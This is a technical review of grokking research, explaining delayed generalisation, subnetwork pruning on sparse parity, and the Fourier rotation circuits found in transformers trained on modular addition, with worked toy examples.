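# Dense and Sparse Subnetworks in Grokking: Does Delayed Generalisation Come from Abandoning a Shortcut?

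## Generalisation long after memorisation: the phenomenon and the terms

In grokking, a neural network fits its training data early, does badly on unseen examples for a long time, and then learns to answer those correctly too. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the function gives the right answers on a set of examples. Researchers hold some examples back to test whether the network has learned the rule behind the answers (it generalises) or has only fitted the training examples (it memorises, or overfits). Accuracy on the training and held-out examples usually rises more or less together, but in grokking the gap between them can last for hundreds of thousands of training steps.

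One explanation of the delay is that a large, diffuse part of the network, which has only fitted the training examples, makes the predictions at first, and a small part that computes the rule makes them later. In this account, memorisation resembles a shortcut that the network eventually abandons. A competing explanation is that the network is slow to learn useful internal features.

### The report of 2022

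In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described the effect and named it with a word from a Robert Heinlein novel that means to understand something thoroughly. They worked with tables of binary operations, which are rules that combine any two symbols into a third. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on a random part of each table and had it fill in the rest, which they compare to solving a Sudoku. The symbols were arbitrary labels that didn't show, for example, that 12 comes after 11, so the network could learn about a number only from the equations in which it appeared.

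In the best-known run, the operation was division modulo 97 (arithmetic that wraps round at 97), and the network trained on half of the table. Training accuracy came close to 100% in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half hardly improved before step 100,000 and came close to 100% only near step one million. This is the most extreme case, from a run designed to show how late generalisation can begin. It used ten times the paper's usual limit of 100,000 steps and no weight decay, a training setting explained below.

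Engineers often stop training when the error on held-out data begins to rise, since they expect little improvement after that point. Here the held-out error rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell again, so stopping when it began to rise would have ended training before the network reached a perfect score. It is also hard to see where the improvement comes from, because, as Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) point out in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, the network arrives at the correct rule without any new evidence, training only on examples it already gets right.

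The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. Power and colleagues saw it when the training set was close to the smallest that allowed generalisation; with more data, the two accuracy curves ran closer together. When they trained a network on 25 to 30% of one table's entries, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) tested 384 configurations of a small network on modular arithmetic and found that generalisation came about four times sooner when the data was doubled, but only about 1.2 times sooner when the network's width was doubled. For some tables, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, Power and colleagues saw no generalisation within their step limit even with 95% of the entries in training.

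In a recent replication that shows a typical delay, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained a two-layer network on a fifth of the addition table modulo 97. In their reference run, the network fitted the training pairs at step 1,000 and passed 99% accuracy on the rest at step 33,000. Of five runs with these settings and different random starting points, one did not generalise within 400,000 steps. Test accuracy in the reference run stayed near 20% during the delay, compared with about 1% for random guessing. This is probably because the network adds the codes of its two inputs and so treats 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 alike, and about a fifth of the held-out pairs are training pairs in reverse order. "Memorisation" is therefore a slightly loose name for the early phase, since the network already gets some held-out pairs right.

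In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) trained twenty networks on a table of 120 permutations. All had fitted the training data by step 390, but the median network generalised at step 64,050, the quickest at 27,600 and the slowest at 160,500. To measure the delay, Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, divides the step at which test accuracy crosses a threshold by the step at which training accuracy does. This ratio is 33 for the reference run on addition, more than 160 for the median permutation network and at least 1,000 for the division run of 2022.

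The term "grokking" may also cover more than one phenomenon. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reproduces a late, abrupt closing of the gap between training and test error in a linear network that cannot memorise its training sample. Most of the evidence on grokking comes from a few tasks, and if several mechanisms can produce the same error curves, findings on those tasks may not hold on others.

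### Two tasks

The most common of these is modular addition: given a and b, return a + b mod p, the remainder after dividing the sum by p. Clocks do this with p = 12, where 9 + 5 gives 2. Zhao works through a small case with p = 5, where the training set might hold 1 + 2 → 3, 1 + 4 → 0 and 3 + 4 → 2. A lookup table that stores only these three lines has no answer for 2 + 4, while the rule gives 1. Both have zero training error, so training accuracy cannot distinguish them. The full table has p² entries. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses p = 113, which makes 12,769 entries. Its network trained on 30% of the pairs and generalised after roughly 10,000 passes through them.

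The other task is sparse parity, in which the input is a string of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The k positions are the same for every example, but the network has to learn which they are. For example, if n = 5 and the relevant positions are 2, 4 and 5, the answer for the input (+1, −1, +1, +1, −1) is (−1) × (+1) × (−1) = +1. Changing the sign of the second number would reverse the answer, but changing the first would have no effect because it isn't part of the product.

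Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, chose this problem because it needs little data but a great deal of computation. With n = 40 and k = 3, the setting in which Merrill and colleagues studied grokking, there are 9,880 possible triples of positions, and about two dozen random examples normally rule out all but one. But a guess with two of the three positions right predicts the answer no better than a coin toss, so it gives no hint that it is close to the correct triple.

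In both tasks, the held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples. For modular addition, they are the entries of the addition table left out of training. "Transfer" here means success on these held-out examples, not on a new task or a different kind of input.

### What training does to the weights

A hidden neuron is a unit between a network's input and its output. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds up the products. In the commonest design it passes the sum on if it is positive and passes on zero otherwise. Consider a toy network with four hidden neurons that computes the product of two inputs x₁ and x₂, each +1 or −1:

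- A receives 2x₁ + 2x₂
- B receives −1.5x₁ − 1.5x₂
- C receives 0.3x₁ − 0.1x₂
- D receives −0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂

The output layer adds the four results and subtracts 2. A positive score stands for the answer +1, a negative score for −1.

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the scores are. Merrill and colleagues use the hinge loss, which for one example is max(0, 1 − score × correct answer). It is zero once the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1. Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. At each step, it calculates which small change to the weights would reduce the loss fastest, and makes that change.

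Weight norm is the overall size of a set of weights, usually the square root of the sum of their squares. For the weights entering neuron A it is √(2² + 2²), or 2.83. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at each step, in addition to whatever the data demand. Barak and colleagues write the combined update as

θ ← (1 − λ)θ − η × (gradient of the loss),

where θ stands for the weights, η for the step size and λ for the strength of the decay. With λ = 0.001, a weight on which the data exert no pull falls to about 37% of its size in 1,000 steps.

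Once the toy network has fitted its data, its loss is zero on all four possible inputs, so the gradient is zero too. Only weight decay then changes the weights, until some score becomes so small that the loss rises above zero and its gradient counteracts the decay. Weight decay is therefore an obvious candidate for what drives the changes during the delay in grokking. It is not always required, since the 2022 division run grokked without it.

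### Pruning, with four neurons

Pruning means setting chosen weights or neurons to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest first, on the assumption that they contribute little. In the toy network, the norms of the incoming weights are 2.83 for A, 2.12 for B, 0.32 for C and 0.22 for D, so it removes D first, then C, then B. The scores change as follows.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Correct answer | All four neurons | A and B | A alone |
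|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | +1 | 2.2 | 2 | 2 |
| (+1, −1) | −1 | −1.6 | −2 | −2 |
| (−1, +1) | −1 | −1.7 | −2 | −2 |
| (−1, −1) | +1 | 1.1 | 1 | −2 |

Removing C and D leaves the sign of every score unchanged, but removing B flips the last one. Merrill and colleagues define the active subnetwork as the smallest set of highest-norm neurons that reproduces all the full network's predictions on a given set of inputs. Here it consists of A and B. The effective sparsity is the number of neurons in the active subnetwork, in this case 2. Despite the name, a lower number means a sparser network. The measure compares the subnetwork's predictions with the full network's, whether or not those are correct, so it also works on a network that has only memorised. A mask records the result of pruning as a list of ones and zeros. The neuron-level mask here is 1, 1, 0, 0.

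### Circuits, representations and readouts

To explain how the surviving neurons produce the answer, researchers look for a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a part of the network's computational graph, made up of components and the connections that carry information between them, that together contribute to some behaviour. In the toy network, neuron A responds only when both inputs are +1, neuron B responds only when both are −1, and the output layer turns a strong response from either into the answer +1. Together they form a generalising circuit because they compute the rule, whereas a memorising circuit would fit only the training examples.

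A network can also be divided by depth. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) write it as f(x) = Wφ(x), where φ(x) is the representation, the vector of activations entering the last layer, and W is the readout, the linear last layer that turns that vector into an answer. For the input (+1, +1), the toy network's representation is (4, 0, 0.2, 0), and its readout adds the entries and subtracts 2. A network can fail on new examples because its representation lacks the necessary information or because its readout uses the available information poorly.

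### Two accounts of the delay

Merrill and colleagues, who studied sparse parity, propose a dense-to-sparse account in which two largely separate subnetworks compete. Before the transition, a dense subnetwork with many active neurons determines the network's predictions and generalises poorly. Afterwards, a sparse subnetwork with very few active neurons determines the predictions and gets unseen examples right.

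In the rival account, the delay is the time a network takes to learn good representations. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, illustrate this with ordinary addition. Their network assigns each number a vector, adds the vectors of the two inputs and passes the sum to a decoder that outputs the answer. Suppose 6 + 8 = 14 is in the training set and 5 + 9 is not. If training has arranged the vectors at equal steps along a line, the vectors for 5 and 9 have the same sum as those for 6 and 8, so the decoder returns 14 for both pairs. If the vectors are scattered at random, the decoder can fit every training pair and have no basis for answering 5 + 9.

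Later accounts differ on how the learning proceeds. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that the network first fits the data using its initial features almost unchanged, and learns useful features late. Chou and colleagues find that representations improve slowly from early on, while the readout adapts faster and fits the training data. Jeong and colleagues describe the delay as a search for a particular low-dimensional subspace, which they can calculate for their tasks before training starts.

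Both accounts can be true of the same run, since a network that ends up relying on six neurons has also changed its representation. They differ in how they explain the delay. If competition between subnetworks causes it, weakening the memorising subnetwork should make the transition happen earlier. If representation learning causes it, a network that starts with good features should have little or no delay, and the early memorisation is just what a readout produces when it has only poor features.

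### Whether memorisation is a shortcut

A shortcut is a way of getting training examples right that fails on inputs where the intended rule still holds. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them and fails on a cow at the beach. The paper also describes a network trained to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved.

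Calling the early phase of grokking a shortcut is an interpretation. Merrill and colleagues do not use the word and write instead of competition between subnetworks. Geirhos and colleagues use a stricter scheme, which separates overfitting solutions, which fail on new data of the same kind, from shortcuts, which fail only when conditions change. Under that scheme, a network that has memorised half a division table has learned an overfitting solution. But they also compare shortcut learning to a student who learns a chapter by rote, and the broader definition given above covers both kinds of solution. The difference matters for later experiments with deliberately planted cues, because the memorising network fails an ordinary held-out test, whereas the cow classifier passes as long as the test pictures also show cows on grass.

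## Pruning by weight size: the sparse parity experiment

The dense-to-sparse account comes from a small experiment on sparse parity that Merrill and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2023. Throughout training, they measured how many neurons were needed to reproduce the network's predictions. This number fell sharply just as the network began to answer unseen examples correctly.

### The network and its training

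The task was (40,3)-parity, the version of sparse parity in which three of 40 inputs determine the answer. The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and computed

f(x) = uᵀσ(Wx + b).

The input string is x, and W holds the weights from the 40 inputs to the 1,000 neurons. The vector b holds the biases, which are constants added to each neuron's weighted sum of inputs. The function σ, known as the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero, and u holds the weights the output layer uses to add up the neurons' outputs. The sign of f(x) is the network's answer. The network has 42,000 adjustable numbers and only 1,000 training examples, so it can easily fit the examples without finding the rule.

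Merrill and colleagues used the hinge loss, a weight decay of 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, and updated the weights after every 32 examples. They trained five networks, each with its own training set and random starting weights, and tested all of them on the same 100 strings.

The delay in this set-up is short. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, repeated the experiment with twenty runs. On average, the networks fitted the training examples after 70 passes through the data and reached perfect test accuracy after 137. Generalisation took about twice as long as memorisation, compared with 33 times as long in Manir and Rupa's run on modular addition. An explanation for this twofold delay may not apply to a thousandfold delay.

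### Counting the neurons that matter

The count is the effective sparsity defined earlier, which is the number of highest-norm neurons needed to reproduce every prediction of the full network on a given set of inputs. These inputs can be the training examples, so the collapse in active neurons is visible without test data.

The criterion is strict, because one changed prediction among 1,000 raises the count. A network that fits many examples by a narrow margin will look dense even if a few hundred neurons supply most of each score. The ranking also ignores the outgoing weights in u, so a neuron with large incoming weights and no influence on the output still adds to the count if it ranks above one the network needs. High counts are therefore harder to interpret than low ones. If six neurons reproduce every prediction, the network does not need the other 994 for those inputs.

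### What changed at the transition

Effective sparsity fell by orders of magnitude as test loss dropped and test accuracy jumped from chance to 100%. Nanda and colleagues had already reported sparsity after grokking in the frequencies that a modular-addition network uses, whereas here it appeared in the neurons themselves.

Merrill and colleagues then traced the neurons of the final active subnetwork back through training. For comparison, they tracked the remaining neurons and a random group of the same size as the subnetwork. The average norms of the three groups were similar until slightly before the transition, when those of the subnetwork's neurons began to grow rapidly. Most other neurons shrank towards zero. Plots of single neurons show that those that dominated during memorisation grew a little and then died away, while those that dominated later were inactive during that phase.

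They also checked how well each group, on its own, reproduced the full network's answers on the test strings. At the transition, the final neurons came to match the full network completely, while the remaining neurons agreed with it less than before. This is the most direct evidence for a handover from one set of neurons to another. The results looked the same with a tenth of the weight decay.

Merrill and colleagues attribute the sparsification to weight decay, which becomes the main influence on the weights once the training loss is almost zero. The timing in Leon's runs is consistent with this explanation. In standard gradient descent, a step size of 0.1 and a decay of 0.01 shrink an unused weight by 0.1% per update. The 67 passes between fitting and generalising amount to about 2,100 updates, which would shrink such a weight to roughly an eighth of its size. *A Theoretical Framework for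 Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) describes the same two stages in a two-layer network on another task. The network fits its data quickly, and its weight norm starts to fall only after a time of about 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the decay.

### How growing weights make a network sparse

Growth can lead to sparsity, even though people usually associate sparsity with small weights, because effective sparsity depends on which neurons decide the sign of the score. Suppose that, for some input, six neurons together contribute +2 and the other 994 contribute −3. The full network's score is −1, so the six alone do not reproduce its answer. If the six neurons' contribution grows fivefold to +10 and the rest stays the same, the full score is +7 and the six alone give the same sign. The network has become effectively sparse on this input, although no weight has reached zero.

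Shrinking the other 994 contributions has the same effect. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, a 2024 theoretical paper, studies networks trained by a variant of gradient descent that uses only the signs of the gradients. In these networks, the weights of "good" neurons on the relevant inputs stay constant while those of "bad" neurons shrink, so the good neurons come to dominate without growing. Merrill and colleagues observed growth and decay together, and their measurements do not show how much each contributed.

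### Six, eight or four neurons

The five final subnetworks contained 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Merrill and colleagues compared these sizes with those of networks they could write down by hand.

The eight-neuron construction is a lookup table for the three relevant inputs. Their signs have 2³ = 8 possible combinations, and each neuron responds to exactly one of them. The output layer gives a positive weight to the four neurons whose input signs multiply to +1 and a negative weight to the other four. In logic, a formula that lists the accepted combinations one by one is in disjunctive normal form. For a product of k inputs, the same method takes 2ᵏ neurons.

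With three inputs, two neurons can be saved. The six-neuron construction keeps a detector for each combination whose product is +1:

- σ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)
- σ(−x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 2)
- σ(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 2)
- σ(x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − 2)

Each of these outputs 1 for its own combination and 0 for all others, and has an output weight of +10. Two broader neurons, σ(−x₁ − x₂ + 10x₃ − 9) and σ(x₁ − x₂ − 10x₃ − 9), have output weights of −1. Together they respond to all four combinations whose product is −1. For example, for (+1, −1, +1) the first broad neuron outputs 1 and every other neuron outputs 0, so the score is −1. The broad neurons also respond to two combinations whose product is +1, but there they only reduce the score from 10 to 7, so the sign is right in all eight cases.

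A reviewer of the paper pointed out a still smaller solution with four neurons. It uses only the number of negative inputs, which the sum X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ determines. The four neurons output h₁ = 1, h₂ = σ(X − 1), h₃ = σ(X + 1) and h₄ = σ(−X − 1), and the score is h₁ + 2h₂ − h₃ − h₄.

| Sum X | Negative inputs | Correct answer | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | +1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
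| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 2 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −3 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

None of the five training runs ended with four neurons, possibly because weight decay penalises the size of the weights and not the number of neurons. If each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are balanced to minimise the sum of the squares of all weights and biases, that sum is 18 for the four-neuron network. An eight-neuron network whose neurons receive ±x₁ ± x₂ ± x₃ − 1, one for each choice of signs, can produce the same scores with a sum of 16, so weight decay does not favour the smaller network.

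The only evidence that the trained networks match the constructions is their neuron counts, and Merrill and colleagues present the match as speculation. They also trained networks on products of four inputs. These sparsified at the transition too, so the main finding does not depend on k = 3. But the paper shows these runs only as curves and gives no final sizes, so they do not test the proposed construction. Final sizes would have been a good test, because a lookup table for four inputs needs 16 neurons, whereas a network that works from the sum needs only five.

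### What the dense network has learned

Merrill and colleagues also doubt that the early network only memorises. They base this on two-layer transformers they trained on the addition and division tables from the 2022 report. Before the transition, test accuracy on addition matched the share of held-out pairs that appeared in reverse order in the training set. On division, which isn't commutative, it was close to zero. Manir and Rupa's addition network had the same head start on reversed pairs.

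This is weak evidence about dense subnetworks, because Merrill and colleagues did not report active neurons for the transformers, and their parity networks stayed near chance until the transition.

### What the design leaves open

The norm of a few neurons rises, the network sparsifies and test accuracy jumps, all at about the same time. Merrill and colleagues think it likely that the growth causes the sparse subnetwork to take over, but they did not manipulate either the growth or the sparsity. They did not stop those neurons from growing to see whether the transition failed, or remove the dense subnetwork early to see whether the transition came sooner. Slow feature learning could produce the same sequence if a few neurons first become useful and then grow because they are useful. Slow feature learning is also consistent with what Sanguino Baustiste, Bachmann and colleagues found in *Feature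 Learning Dynamics under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task*, that the features available early in training are spurious and later ones line up with the relevant inputs.

Part of the growth curve follows from how the neurons were chosen. The final subnetwork consists of the neurons with the highest norms at the end of training, so they must have outgrown the rest at some point. The informative findings are that they do so just before the transition and that six or eight of them are enough to reproduce every prediction, because the selection method guarantees neither.

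The task also favours a sparse final network. Only three of the 40 inputs matter, and four neurons are enough for an exact solution, so nearly all of a 1,000-neuron layer is unnecessary once the network has learned the rule. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) conjecture that networks grok on parity only because such a sparse solution exists, but they leave testing this to future work. With a single hidden layer, removing a neuron just removes its term from a sum. In a deeper network, it changes the input to every later layer, and the norm of a neuron's incoming weights is a poorer guide to its importance.

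### Making parity networks sparse on purpose

Leon carried out some of the missing manipulation in 2026. The experiment kept the parity task and training settings of Merrill and colleagues and added up to seven brain-inspired mechanisms in different combinations. The most relevant mechanism here kept only the largest 35% of the connections into the hidden layer and revised the selection every ten passes through the data. With only this mechanism added, the network reached perfect test accuracy at pass 43 instead of pass 137.

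Leon combined it with a rule called homeostasis, which makes neurons harder to activate if they respond too often and easier to activate if they respond too rarely. These networks fitted the training data at pass 19 and generalised at pass 22, so the delay almost vanished. Their active subnetworks averaged about 7.2 neurons, similar to the earlier counts of six and eight.

This is better evidence than a coincidence in time, because Leon imposed the sparsity and generalisation came sooner. It still doesn't show that the speed-up came from weakening a memorising subnetwork. Cutting 65% of the connections leaves the average neuron with about 14 of its 40 inputs. Only three of the 40 matter to the task, so dropping the weakest connections may simply help the network find them, as an account based on features would predict. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing masks that are equally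 sparse but keep different connections. Homeostasis alone, which cuts no connections, also brought generalisation forward, to pass 69.

Other researchers have intervened on weight decay or the weight norm. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, used a deeper parity network with four hidden layers of 128 neurons and strings of 50 numbers. At many points between fitting and generalisation, they raised or lowered weight decay for 500 passes and then restored it. Early in this period, the changes shifted the transition, but the shifts did not consistently follow the strength of the decay. Later, while test accuracy was still at chance, stronger decay reliably made the transition happen earlier and weaker decay delayed it. This supports a causal role for weight decay, at least in the later part of the delay.

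The same experiment suggests that long, clean delays are rare in deeper parity networks. Lin and Wang looked for runs in which test accuracy first rose at least 5,000 passes after fitting, then climbed quickly and steadily to at least 95%. Only 24 of 508 runs met these conditions.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, held the total weight norm of parity networks at chosen values during training. A high norm had the same effect as weak weight decay. The dense-to-sparse account, however, concerns a few neurons that grow while the others shrink. A network's total norm can stay the same while its weight moves from hundreds of neurons to six. Fuangkawinsombut (2024), in *Beyond Memorization*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied the onset of grokking on parity under different network configurations and training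 conditions, including weight decay.

### Sparsification beyond parity

Hutchison and Yevick (2025), in *Grokking in the Ising Model*, looked for the same change in a deeper network trained on a task from physics. The Ising model is a grid of spins that each point up or down, and its energy depends on how many neighbouring spins point the same way. Hutchison and Yevick trained a network with four hidden layers of 48 neurons to sort 8 × 8 grids into four energy bands. They used 4,000 examples and unusually large starting weights, which lengthen the delay before the network generalises.

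Between passes 10,000 and 17,000, test accuracy rose to about 83%. Meanwhile, many neurons became inactive and many weights shrank almost to zero, especially in the deeper layers. Without weight decay, test accuracy stayed at 55%. The energy depends on all 64 spins, so this network could not have become sparse just by ignoring irrelevant inputs. Hutchison and Yevick counted weights smaller than 0.01. This measure is weaker than the one used for parity because it shows that weights shrank, but not that the remaining ones are enough to reproduce the predictions.

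Their early network is also hard to describe as either memorising or generalising. Its 55% accuracy is more than twice the 25% expected from guessing among four equally common bands, although Hutchison and Yevick call its predictions meaningless and unrelated to the physics. The network also did not just copy the label of the most similar training grid. When Hutchison and Yevick flipped two spins in every training grid, about 80% of the grids stayed in the same band, so copying labels would have been right about 80% of the time. The network scored 55% on these grids before it grokked and about 85% afterwards.

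Leon's second task has 40,000 inputs and 200 training examples, which fall into four clusters. Each of the two classes consists of two clusters on opposite sides. In twelve configurations without homeostasis, no fully connected network reached 90% test accuracy within 5,000 steps, but all twelve did with 35% of the connections. With homeostasis, sparser networks reached 90% sooner in all 17 comparisons but reached perfect accuracy later in 16 of them.

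The order of events also varies between tasks. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (Salah and Yevick, 2025) found that in modular addition, the share of inactive neurons falls quickly while the network memorises and rises again later. Both the turning point and generalisation come sooner with stronger weight decay. *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks* (Golechha, 2024) tracked activation sparsity, the share of inactive neurons, on real-world data. According to Hutchison and Yevick's summary of that work, activation sparsity rises and levels off while test accuracy is still low. On parity, by contrast, the number of active neurons collapses at the same time as accuracy jumps. If a network can become sparse well before it generalises, sparsity is not sufficient for generalisation.

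A network can also become simpler without using fewer neurons. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) studies two-layer ReLU networks that start from large weights. They fit the data quickly, and under weight decay their neurons then turn towards a few shared directions. One neuron can replace a hundred that point the same way, but an active subnetwork that needs all hundred still has an effective sparsity of 100. Networks that start from small weights reach similarly concentrated solutions without weight decay or a separate phase of rapid fitting, so the concentrated structure can form without an earlier memorising phase to compete against.

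Experiments with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, raise a further difficulty for the dense-to-sparse account. When Hutchison and Yevick added dropout to a wider version of their network at rates above about 5%, training and test accuracy rose almost together. The number of significant neurons stayed roughly constant, and they argue that random removal prevents a stable subnetwork from forming. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) reports that transformers that send each input through only one of several parallel blocks learned modular addition more reliably than ordinary ones. All twenty runs reached 99% test accuracy within 40,000 passes, compared with twelve of twenty for ordinary transformers. Dropout produced a comparable speed-up, so the paper treats the gain as a side effect of sparse training. Weight decay tends to leave a stable sparse subnetwork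 in these tasks, but with dropout the Ising network could generalise sooner without forming one.

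## Circuits read out of networks that do modular arithmetic

Pruning shows how many neurons a network needs, but not what they compute. Nanda and colleagues worked out the computation in a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113, and found that it adds numbers by rotation, much as a clock hand does. They then tracked this mechanism through training to see what changed inside the network while its test accuracy was still low.

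### Adding by rotation

If the numbers 0 to p − 1 are equally spaced around a circle, adding b to a modulo p means starting at a and moving b steps around. The sum wraps around automatically because a full turn leads back to the start. The steps can also be k times as long, so that counting through all p numbers takes k full turns. This k is the frequency, and each step is a turn by the angle w = 2πk/p.

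The transformer does this in three stages:

1. Its embedding, the table that assigns each input number a vector, contains cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a few frequencies, and the same for b.
2. Its middle layers multiply these values and combine them using two identities from trigonometry: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, its output layers compute cos(w(a + b − c)) and add up the results for all the frequencies in use.

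A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. This happens when c equals a + b modulo p, so the correct answer gets the largest score.

Take 2 + 4 modulo 5, where the answer is 1. At frequency 1, each step is 72°, so 2 becomes (cos 144°, sin 144°) = (−0.809, 0.588) and 4 becomes (cos 288°, sin 288°) = (0.309, −0.951). The first identity gives (−0.809)(0.309) − (0.588)(−0.951) = 0.309, and the second gives 0.951. These are the cosine and sine of 72°, the position of the number 1. The scores for the five possible answers are:

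| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but adding a second increases that answer's lead from 0.691 to 2.5. The extra frequencies matter more with p = 113. At frequency 14, a wrong answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its two scores nearly cancel when added.

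Nanda and colleagues' main network used five of the 56 available frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in its output scores. Deleting any one of these frequencies from the outputs raised the loss markedly, while deleting everything else lowered the loss by 70%. Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights used the same method with three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies varied between networks.

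### Three phases of training

Knowing the final mechanism, Nanda and colleagues could measure it at earlier points in training. They used three measures:

- Restricted loss is the network's loss after deleting everything from its outputs except the key frequencies and a constant. It is low if the rotation circuit can answer on its own.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after deleting only the key frequencies. It is low if the network can fit those examples without the rotation circuit, in other words by memorising.
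- The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, here measures how unevenly the weights are spread over the frequencies. It is 0 if all frequencies have equal norms. If five of 56 had equal norms and the rest had none, it would be 0.91.

The main run then divides into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
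| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The sum of squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, when the Gini coefficient also rises sharply. All five networks finished memorising at around epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but they reached the later phases at different times.

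Test accuracy jumps late because both mechanisms contribute to the same output. On a training pair, both raise the score of the right answer, so the network is correct whichever mechanism is stronger. The memorising components were not fitted to the held-out pairs, so on those they can raise the score of a wrong answer. Suppose that the rotation circuit gives the right answer a lead of 2, while the memorising components add 5 to some wrong answer. The network stays wrong until weight decay reduces the 5 to below 2. If many held-out pairs cross this threshold at about the same time, accuracy jumps even though every weight has changed gradually. In line with this, Nanda and colleagues found that deleting everything but the key frequencies improved the network's accuracy during training.

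Restricted loss may make the early circuit look somewhat better than it is. The calculation relies on knowing which frequencies the trained network will end up using. It also averages over all 12,769 pairs, including the training pairs, so answers that the network has only memorised can improve the filtered scores on held-out pairs. This can't fully explain how good the early circuit looks, because restricted loss stayed high while the network was memorising.

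Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, used a check that avoids both problems. They trained twenty networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31, using an unusual update rule with fixed-length steps. At intervals, they fitted a separate readout to the hidden activations, using only training pairs. This readout reached 90% accuracy on held-out pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network's own readout did, so useful features existed well before they were reflected in test accuracy.

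### How early the circuit appears

In sparse parity, the norms of the winning neurons began to grow only slightly before the transition. In Nanda and colleagues' run, the rotation circuit started forming 8,000 epochs before test loss dropped. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the experiments measured different things. Merrill and colleagues tracked the size of neurons and their influence on the answer. Both can stay small while the neurons' weights are already turning towards the relevant inputs. They had no measure like restricted loss, which would have revealed a weak but correct circuit.

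The interval is also shorter in other networks. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained transformers on addition modulo 97 and analysed the 29 that grokked. All 29 had fitted their training data by step 250, and they reached 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000. On average, restricted loss was halfway down about 1,970 steps before a network reached that accuracy, and excluded loss was halfway up about 1,030 steps before. Most of the delay had therefore passed before the circuit worked even moderately well.

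Each explanation therefore fits part of the delay. During the longer, earlier part, the network has no good general solution for memorisation to mask, which fits the slow-feature-learning account. In the last part, a working circuit exists but memorising components mask it, as the dense-to-sparse account describes. The parts overlap, since excluded loss already rises during circuit formation, which means the network is losing its memorised solution while it builds the general one.

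### Counting neurons and counting frequencies

The final solution in Nanda and colleagues' network is sparse in frequencies but not in neurons, so the two kinds of sparsity need not go together. It uses five of 56 frequencies, but 433 of the 512 hidden neurons each closely follow a single frequency. On average, almost 90 neurons share each key frequency, though only 44 follow frequency 14. The parity networks, by contrast, ended with an effective sparsity of six or eight out of 1,000 neurons.

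Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, varied the number of neurons in use without changing the algorithm. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31. To count the neurons in use, they took the norm a of each neuron's outgoing weights and calculated (Σa)²/Σa². If 100 neurons have equal norms and the rest have norms of zero, this gives 100. Unlike effective sparsity, this measure depends only on the weights, not on the network's predictions.

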